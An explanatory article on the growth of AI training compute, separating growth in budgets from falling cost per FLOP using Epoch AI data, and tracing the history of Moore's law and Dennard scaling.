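# AI spending trends and hardware cost trends: how far each can be extrapolated

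## How does a spending trend differ from a cost-per-unit trend?

The amount of computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Such growth can happen because companies spend more on computation or because each dollar buys more of it. A spending trend is growth over time in the money devoted to AI computing. A cost-per-unit trend is a steady fall in the cost of one unit of a technology's output, such as one arithmetic step on a chip or one watt of solar capacity. Forecasting the size of future AI systems requires projecting both.

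### Counting computation

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is a measure of chip speed, in operations per second.

Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, uses chip time to estimate the computation needed to train ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. The largest version took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which could mean 2,500 chips for one day or 250 chips for ten. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Real training runs fall well short of this maximum because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 chip-days by 125 trillion FLOP/s, by 0.3 and by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives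 about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Such totals normally cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that companies leave out versions of a model that they later discard. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the total computation behind a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

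### Exponential growth and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, rather than rising by the same amount. At fivefold yearly growth, 1 becomes 5 after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. This is the same rate as doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For a yearly growth factor *g*, the doubling time in years is log 2 divided by log *g*.

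On an ordinary graph, that series looks flat for a few years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples take up equal distances, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and any slowdown appears as a bend.

On a logarithmic scale, an increase in spending from $1 billion to $10 billion looks as big as one from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the second requires a hundred times as much additional money. The trend in cost per FLOP, by contrast, can continue without anyone having to find extra money.

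### The compute identity

One equation, true by definition, ties the two trends together:

compute bought = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The second factor is price-performance, the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys. The two factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. For example, a hypothetical company spends $100 million on chips in its first year, when each dollar buys one unit of compute. In the second year it triples its budget, and better chips give 1.5 units per dollar. In the third year it halves its budget while chips improve at the same pace.

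| Year | Budget ($ million) | Units per dollar | Compute bought (million units) | All compute bought so far (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.50 | 450 | 550 |
| 3 | 150 | 2.25 | 338 | 888 |

Between the first and second years, the compute bought grew 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, the budget contributed 0.477 of the 0.653 total, or nearly three quarters, and the chips contributed the other 0.176. In the third year the budget halved, but compute purchases fell by only a quarter because the chips had improved. If the company then kept its budget at $150 million, chip progress alone would bring its yearly purchases above the second-year peak within another year.

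The price of a chip pays for its speed, but the total FLOP its owner gets also depends on how long and how fully the chip runs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart covering the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI runs on, therefore gives price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar. It adjusts prices for inflation and leaves out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

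### Why budgets and unit costs behave differently

Spending continues only if someone approves a new budget each year. Having spent $300 million last year commits nobody to spending it again, and a board or lender that loses confidence can withdraw within weeks. The size of the economy also limits spending. A budget that began at 1% of an economy's output and tripled every year would pass 80% after four years and exceed the whole economy after five. Rapid growth in spending therefore has to slow at some point, although this arithmetic doesn't show when, and investors may lose interest long before spending reaches that limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and warned that rapid growth was not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

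A low unit cost, by contrast, reflects knowledge. Once engineers know how to design and manufacture a faster chip, the designs, production methods and trained staff survive a bad year for investment. The size of the economy also doesn't limit how far a unit cost can fall, though physics may eventually do so.

The price of a single chip can rise while the cost of computation falls. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is also about 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

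Price-performance has improved unevenly. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI has divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. The result rose only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The straight line through these figures averages the slow and fast periods, and a forecaster with only eighteen months of data could have drawn a very different one.

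Unit costs rarely rise for long, but prices can, as GPU rents did in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen 40%. By the autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was citing data showing that rents for the newer H200 had risen 160% since January. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

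Components followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a Counterpoint estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose to roughly 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that some server makers raised their prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts.

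Sellers raised prices because demand exceeded what the factories could supply, so these increases are not evidence that the industry had become worse at making chips. Still, a company renting GPUs that year got fewer FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's price-performance series misses these increases because it stops at the end of 2025 and uses one fixed price for most chips for their whole time on sale.

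### Buying, renting and using up hardware

"Dollars spent" can refer to several very different amounts. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A company that buys a cluster of chips pays for it up front, then uses it for many training runs. The amortised cost of a run is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A company without its own chips rents them by the hour, and the rent also has to cover the owner's other costs and profit.

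Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have cost about $800 million to buy. The amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, was about $40 million. When they priced training runs at public cloud rates, the costs were on average about twice the amortised costs. They think this method probably overstates what leading developers pay, since most own their chips or negotiate private deals.

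Their amortisation rule rests on the cost-per-unit trend itself. A chip loses value mainly because better ones come out, so they wrote hardware down at the pace at which price-performance had been improving, which takes it to about 72% of its original value after a year. For a run on new chips the rule is approximately:

amortised cost per chip = purchase price × (hours used ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A new $30,000 chip that spends 90 days on a training run would account for roughly $2,400. With 10,000 such chips, the developer would need $300 million to buy the hardware and would book about $24 million as the cost of the run.

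The rule assumes that old chips lose value on schedule, which they did not do in 2026. Asianet Newsable also reports that Andreessen Horowitz compared rents with a standard six-year write-down and found that every GPU model earned between 9% and 143% more than that schedule implied. In such a year, an owner's chips lose less value than the rule predicts, while a renter pays more.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Capital expenditure measures how much money someone must raise and put at risk, while amortised cost better reflects the economics of making a model. The choice matters little for growth rates, since Cottier and colleagues found growth of about 2.4 to 2.5 times a year on all three measures, in data that end in 2023. However, the spending levels can differ by a factor of twenty. Compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar on each measure, provided that both terms use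 the same kind of dollar.

Chip prices also leave out the servers, networking and buildings, as Epoch AI cautions. By the multipliers of Cottier and colleagues, a finished cluster costs about twice as much as its chips, excluding the building. A rapid fall in the cost of computation on the chip may not carry over in full to these other parts.

Buyers and users of AI hardware are often different companies, too. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The cloud company records the capital expenditure and the AI developer records the rent, so adding the two together counts much of the hardware twice.

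### Flows and stocks

Spending is a flow, measured per quarter or per year, while the chips installed in data centres are a stock, measured at a given moment. Each year's purchases add to the stock, and retired or broken chips reduce it.

Spending can fall while total computing power grows. When the invented company halved its budget in the third year, its purchases fell from 450 million to 338 million units, but the total it had bought rose from 550 million to 888 million. If no chips had worn out, it would have ended that year with 61% more computing power than it started with. Epoch AI says that even flat capital expenditure could keep increasing the world's stock of AI computing power for years.

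Estimates of the stock of AI chips usually count them in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six months.

A training run can use chips bought in earlier years, so the size of this year's largest model depends less closely on this year's spending. A developer can give more of its chips to a single run, or keep the run going for longer, without buying anything. Both methods have limits, since a developer cannot use more chips than it has and will not wait years for a model to finish training.

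### A difference of degree

Unit costs fall because people pay for research, new production equipment and factories. Buyers of AI chips provide part of that money, since the price of a GPU includes a markup that helps cover its development. A long slump in AI spending could therefore slow the development of the next generations of chips, although engineers would keep what they had already learned.

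Budgets change less easily than this contrast suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. A company halfway through building one has already signed contracts and poured concrete, so it may well finish even if it would no longer choose to start.

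## How much of the growth in AI training compute comes from larger budgets?

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run by using faster chips, using more chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI has estimated how fast each of these grew, using models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release.

For each quantity, the researchers fitted a log-linear trend, which is a straight line through the models' values on a logarithmic scale. They then used a bootstrap to measure how much the slope depended on which models were in the data. They drew models at random from the data to make a new list of the same length, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. They did this 500 times, then took the median slope as the estimate and used the spread of the slopes to measure its uncertainty.

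| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The shares are measured in orders of magnitude. The number of chips, for example, contributes 0.228 of a total of 0.562 a year.

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of about 3.6 times a year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2 times. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers often disclose the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse. Among models with all three values, the product grows 4.3 times a year. The split also depends somewhat on the choice of models, and among the five largest at each date, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Chips may also have spent less time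 idle, but Epoch AI left this out because only 22 models have data on it and the improvement is about 1.1 times a year.

### Why training time cannot keep growing

If the length of training runs grows by a factor of 1.53 a year, it doubles about every 20 months. A three-month run would become a nine-month run in about two and a half years and pass a year about eight months later. In its study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that runs would last between two and nine months.

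Long training runs tie up chips that are losing value, delay the model while competitors release theirs, and lock in the methods the developer chose at the start. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year and the hardware budget is fixed, a developer whose run would take more than about two and a half years would finish sooner by waiting for better chips before starting.

If training runs stopped getting longer, the other two trends would together multiply training compute by 2.4 a year, close to the 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI finds for the performance of the leading AI supercomputers since 2019. Developers would then have to add chips much faster than they have been to keep training compute growing at its recent rate.

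### Converting chips and hours into dollars

Using more chips and running them for longer both raise the cost of training, at least when the developer rents the hardware or counts its depreciation during the run. Together, they increased chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year. Faster chips also cost more each. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the 200-fold performance gain from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 came with a higher price.

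A more direct way to divide the growth is to compare training budgets with price-performance. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute has a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year, and of chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023. These two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the growth in compute:

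share from budgets = log 3.5 ÷ (log 3.5 + log 1.49) = 0.544 ÷ 0.717 = 76%

By this estimate, larger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in hardware price-performance is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, which gives a share between 71% and 80%.

This calculation is less reliable than it looks, because the compute figure starts in 2020, the price-performance figure starts in 2023, and Epoch AI's dashboard gives neither a period nor a method for the cost figure. The cost figure may also have been calculated from the other two rather than measured separately. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates investment growth by dividing compute growth of 5 times a year by hardware progress of 1.4 times a year, which gives 3.57. If Epoch AI did something similar, the cost and price-performance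 rates would multiply back to about 5 regardless of what companies spent.

Estimates for individual models provide a better check. Epoch AI has calculated the amortised cost of many final runs, including energy, in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
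| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training cost rose 20-fold and training compute rose 68-fold, so the larger budget accounts for 71% of the growth in compute on a log scale. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, it accounts for 80%. Cost grew about threefold a year in both intervals. This comparison covers only three models, with costs rounded to one significant figure, but the shares are in the same range as the dashboard's.

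However, the result depends on which models are compared. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, got more FLOP per dollar than Grok 4 did 19 months later. Google trained it on TPUs, AI chips that it designs for its own use and had never sold. Cottier and colleagues therefore valued them between their estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Much of the apparent advantage comes from Google not paying Nvidia's profit margin.

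### Earlier estimates of cost growth

Estimates of how fast training costs grow have varied. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs grew by a factor of about 3.2 (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It combined estimates of training compute with GPU price-performance, and its author warned that a system's true cost could be several times larger or smaller than estimated.

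Cottier and colleagues looked up the hardware used to train individual models instead. From 41 models, they estimated that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The trend line explains only a little over half of the variation in cost between models. When they left out the models trained on TPUs, the growth rate rose to a factor of about 3 a year.

One projection, starting from GPT-4's $40 million training cost, put the cost of the most expensive publicly announced model at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. On the same trend, the most expensive model in July 2025 would have cost about $300 million, well below the estimate for Grok 4.

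Spending growth of 2.4 times a year does not fit with fivefold annual growth in compute, because price-performance would have had to double every year to make up the difference. The two figures cover different models, since Cottier and colleagues included image and game-playing systems and went back to 2016, while the fivefold rate is only for language models since 2020. Epoch AI has little information on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, and the largest known run is still Grok 4.

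### How steps in price-performance distort short trends

Quarterly data from Epoch AI show that chip performance per dollar jumped after the middle of 2024 because spending shifted to Blackwell chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. In late 2024, a dollar spent on the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, bought 1.72 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the older H100 at its 2025 price. The ratio rose to 1.76 a year later only because of the adjustment for inflation, since Epoch AI holds the price of most chips fixed.

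Once nearly everyone has switched, this source of improvement runs out until the next generation arrives. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, average performance per dollar rose only about 2%. Nvidia has begun to ship Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but according to Epoch AI, the company had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

The series has rarely grown at the fitted rate of 49% a year, which averages the flat quarters before Blackwell with the jump that followed. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the twelve quarters in the data, so it reflects uncertainty about the average over that period. It is little help in predicting the size or timing of the next jump, because the data contain only one full change of chip generation.

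The steps also change how much of the growth budgets supply in any given year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to the following for all the AI chips it covers, in constant dollars:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Share of growth from spending | 85% | 43% |

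Across the industry, larger budgets accounted for most of the growth in 2024, but better chips accounted for more than half in 2025. Neither year is a good guide to a typical one, because Blackwell chips reached buyers in volume only at the end of 2024.

Spending on chips grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, while the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the industry because their developers take a rising share of the industry's computing power.

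### From one training run to the whole industry

A final training run uses part of a developer's research compute, which also goes to experiments, synthetic data and models the developer never releases. Besides research, developers use their chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. Each developer uses a fraction of the chips installed worldwide.

Final training runs take up a small part of research computing spending. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of the models it released. They also looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to disclose their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and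 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP in each released model and converted them into dollars, using a range of assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour. They matched each year of spending to models released one quarter later. The result for MiniMax depends a lot on one video model, Hailuo 02, which made up about 40% of the company's training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

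These shares imply that research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, more than the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the development of one model. The newer figures cover all research in a year, including work that fed into no released model. The ratio of research to final-run compute is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

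OpenAI's cloud bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Research accounted for nearly three quarters of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the split between research and inference was roughly even by 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips. If final training runs still took a tenth of its research computing, they used well under 1% of the world total.

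The same work gives estimates for four other leading developers: 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Including OpenAI, the total is about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the chips in operation if new ones take three months to install, or about half if they take six. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders cannot see how those companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers.

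### How a run can outgrow the industry

One developer's final training runs use so little of the world's computing power that they can grow for years by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

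The two leaders may run out of room to increase their share sooner than that. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If growth in the world's stock of computing power settled at that rate while the two leaders' computing power continued to quadruple each year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years. Sales growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

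A company can also gain compute by renting existing chips from another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Some owners won't make such deals, and long-term contracts already cover much of the world's remaining cloud capacity.

A developer can also make its largest training run grow faster than its total computing power by giving final runs more of its research computing. If its total computing power quadrupled each year and its largest run grew fivefold, the run's share would rise by a quarter each year, from 10% to about 20% after three years. That leaves a smaller share for the experiments that show which methods are worth using at full scale, so companies have a reason to limit the shift.

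Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry's. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to buy four times as much computing power each year as the year before. With price-performance improving 1.49 times a year, spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.6 times in 2025.

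## Were Moore's law and related chip trends physical regularities or industry commitments?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in AI training compute, and the chip industry has been cutting the cost of computation for more than sixty years. The best-known description of this progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. If the law describes the physics of silicon, forecasters can extend it until chips reach physical limits. If it describes a timetable that chipmakers keep because they expect one another to keep it, its future depends on their budgets and confidence, much as AI spending does.

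### The cheapest number of components

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, when he made his prediction. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Putting more on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the packaging. It also raises the chance that a defect somewhere ruins the whole chip, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work:

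cost per component = cost of making one chip ÷ (components per chip × yield)

Suppose that every chip costs $1 to make, whatever its size, and that yield falls exponentially with the number of components, to 37% at 50. A component then costs 12 cents on a 10-component chip, 5.4 cents on a 50-component chip and 27 cents on a 200-component chip. Better manufacturing increases the chip size at which components are cheapest and lowers their cost. If engineers halve the defect rate, that size grows from 50 components to 100, and the cost of each component falls to 2.7 cents.

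In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level. The number had doubled roughly every year, and he extended that rate to 1975 to get 65,000 components. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew this trend line through five data points. His claim was about costs, and he thought manufacturers would raise yields as far as was profitable, since doing so required only engineering effort.

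By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and the most complex chips were close to the line he had projected. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its sources. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20× | 27% |
| Finer lines | about 32× | 31% |
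| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100× | 42% |

"Cleverness" mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. The densest chip of 1975, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, wasted almost none, and Moore thought cleverness could give another factor of four at most. He therefore expected doubling to slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

The slowdown came immediately, although Moore had forecast a delay. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that he expected the delay because he knew Intel was developing larger charge-coupled memories. Stray radiation from packaging materials corrupted the data in those memories, and Intel never sold them. Growth after 1975 stayed close to the rate implied by larger chips and finer lines alone, so a forecaster who had combined those two trends would have been more accurate than Moore was with his inside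 information.

### How Dennard scaling worked

Moore's law describes the number of transistors, not their speed or the heat they give off. Dennard scaling, named after IBM engineer Robert Dennard, covers those. In *MOSFET Scaling*, Dennard's manager, Critchlow (1999), recalls that in 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip that cost about a thousandth as much per bit as its existing main memory. To reach that cost, the group had to shrink its transistors fivefold.

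Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. In these transistors, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon below. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel.

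| Quantity | Changes by | If κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | half |
| Voltage | 1/κ | half |
| Current | 1/κ | half |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/κ | half |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | half |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | a quarter |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | a quarter |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

Each row follows from the ones above it. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field stays the same, so electrons move at the same speed and the insulator is under no extra strain. A channel half as wide carries half the current. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. Delay is voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it changes by ½ × ½ ÷ ½ = ½. Power is voltage times current, so it falls to a quarter, as does the circuit's area.

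The same chip area can then hold four times as many circuits, each switching twice as fast, while using the same power, so it does eight times as much computation per joule.

The IBM group tested the rule by building transistors with a 1-micrometre channel and a 20-nanometre insulator, a fifth of the usual sizes. After rescaling the voltages and currents, the group found that the measurements closely matched those of the larger device, although they thought the exact match in current was partly luck. Critchlow records that some of the audience laughed at the insulator when Dennard presented the work in 1972, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit.

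### Why it stopped in the mid-2000s

Dennard and colleagues identified an exception in the same paper. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. The leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ S)

S depends on temperature and hardly at all on device size, so engineers cannot shrink it along with everything else in a chip that has to work at room temperature or above.

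Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, estimate that lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts raises leakage tenfold in a hot chip. By that figure, cutting the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would multiply leakage by a hundred. This mattered little while leakage was a negligible part of a chip's power. By the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, it was a significant part, and a lower threshold would have raised total power for the same performance. Once the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage had to stop falling too, because a transistor slows down as its supply voltage approaches its threshold.

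If dimensions shrink at a fixed voltage, power per unit area rises with the square of the factor by which they shrink. Dennard and colleagues calculated a fourfold increase over two generations. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and instead put more processor cores on each chip. The same paper projected that, with a slightly lower voltage, four times as many processors could run on the same total power after two generations, each about 32% faster. Under the old rule, each would have been twice as fast.

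The industry had anticipated this. In *MOS Scaling*, the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr looked ahead to the next century and warned that the usual insulator would reach a fundamental limit as electrons tunnelled through it. An online comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, that set out guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and judged that leakage would be manageable until then. The comment argues that nobody could know in advance whether someone would find a way around the problem.

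### The case that the industry kept the law

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), new chemicals and new design software, all ready at about the same time. Different companies make them, and each has to start years ahead. Suppose ten suppliers each have a 90% chance of delivering on schedule. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. A supplier that finishes early gains nothing if the others are late, so they all have a reason to want a common date.

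IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an essay by the historian Cyrus Mody, argues that the law gave the chip industry a shared target and a date for reaching it. Chipmakers such as Fairchild and Intel had moved away from basic research and left it to equipment makers, universities and public bodies, which could not see one another's plans in detail. Mody reports the view of another historian, David Brock, that the law resembles an act of Congress, which the industry's leading institutions in effect passed because it was useful. Executives who might seem free to ignore it felt bound by it because they believed their rivals and suppliers were.

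Scholars of technology have made a stronger version of this claim. A text posted in 2009 and credited to Cornelis Disco and Barend van der Meulen argues that Moore's law held because companies, laboratories and governments judged their own and each other's progress against it and worked towards the values it predicted. The text rejects the technical procedures for making chips as an explanation. Mody borrows the phrase "an engine, not a camera" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who applied it to economics because economists help to create the markets they describe. Moore came to think something similar. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

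The industry also coordinated through formal institutions. In 1987 US chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by the federal government. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, their trade body, began publishing technology roadmaps with target dates for line widths, voltages and materials. The 1997 edition projected supply voltages of about 1.2 volts by 2003, close to those of high-performance chips when Dennard scaling ended. An international roadmap followed and set benchmarks for almost every step of manufacturing.

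The industry published the last edition of the international roadmap in 2016. Clock speeds had stalled a decade earlier and the cost of computation was already falling more slowly, so the end of the roadmap looks more like a response to the slowdown than a cause of it. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the roadmap had sustained the pace.

### The case that physics allowed it

The exponential growth began before the institutions existed. Moore showed that the density gain from finer lines stayed on almost the same exponential from around 1960 to 1995, and Sematech didn't exist until 1987. Shared expectations could have driven the growth without a formal body, but Moore's first article dates from 1965, by which time the number of components per chip had already been doubling every year.

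Shrinking a transistor also made it faster, cheaper and more reliable and reduced its power use, so engineers seldom had to trade one improvement for another. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law. He estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960, and the only industry he could find with a remotely comparable record was printing, over the period from stone tablets to newspapers.

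A roadmap can help an industry achieve only the gains that physics allows. The device that stores a bit can shrink until it is down to a few atoms, but a car has to be big enough to carry people. Carmakers could adopt a shared timetable for halving the cost of a car every two years, but they couldn't meet it by making cars smaller.

The end of Dennard scaling is the best evidence for this view. In the early 2000s the industry had its roadmap, its suppliers, plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to keep raising clock speeds, but chipmakers couldn't lower the voltage any further without making leakage worse.

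Mody cites Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, who thinks Moore's law is inherent in the materials and that people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues more modestly that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would melt. That is reasonable for the decades when clock speeds were rising, but transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended because designers held clock speeds down.

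### What it cost to keep the pace

Either way, each generation required investment. Moore recalled that when Intel opened in 1968, a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million by the late 1990s, a thousandfold increase, or about 27% a year. The newer tools processed about as many wafers an hour (wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips), but each wafer had 16 times the area, so the price of a tool rose about 60-fold relative to the silicon it processed. Transistor density grew by a factor of several thousand over a similar period, so the cost per transistor still fell.

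The cost of a whole factory rose in the same way. Moore put plants then under construction at more than $2 billion each and expected work on the first $3 billion plant to start by 1998. He said capital costs were rising much faster than the industry's revenue, and that manufacturers had little room left to compensate by raising yields or using machines more.

A factory that costs twice as much lowers the cost of a transistor only if it sells more than twice as many. If the price of a transistor falls 30% a year, buyers must buy 43% more of them each year just to keep revenue level. For decades they bought far more than that, and Moore credited the industry's progress partly to this "fantastically elastic market". The benefits spread well beyond the chipmakers. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, cited in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, attributes 12% to 19% of US productivity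 growth from 1960 to 2019 to the shrinking of electronic components.

Moore thought growth in chip revenue had to slow. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the same trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by mid-century. He would have been surprised by a share much above 1%, and he concluded that "financial realities" would increasingly set the speed of technical progress.

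Research effort rose too. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about 35% a year, so each researcher contributed a steadily smaller proportional gain. An 18-fold increase over four decades is about 7% a year.

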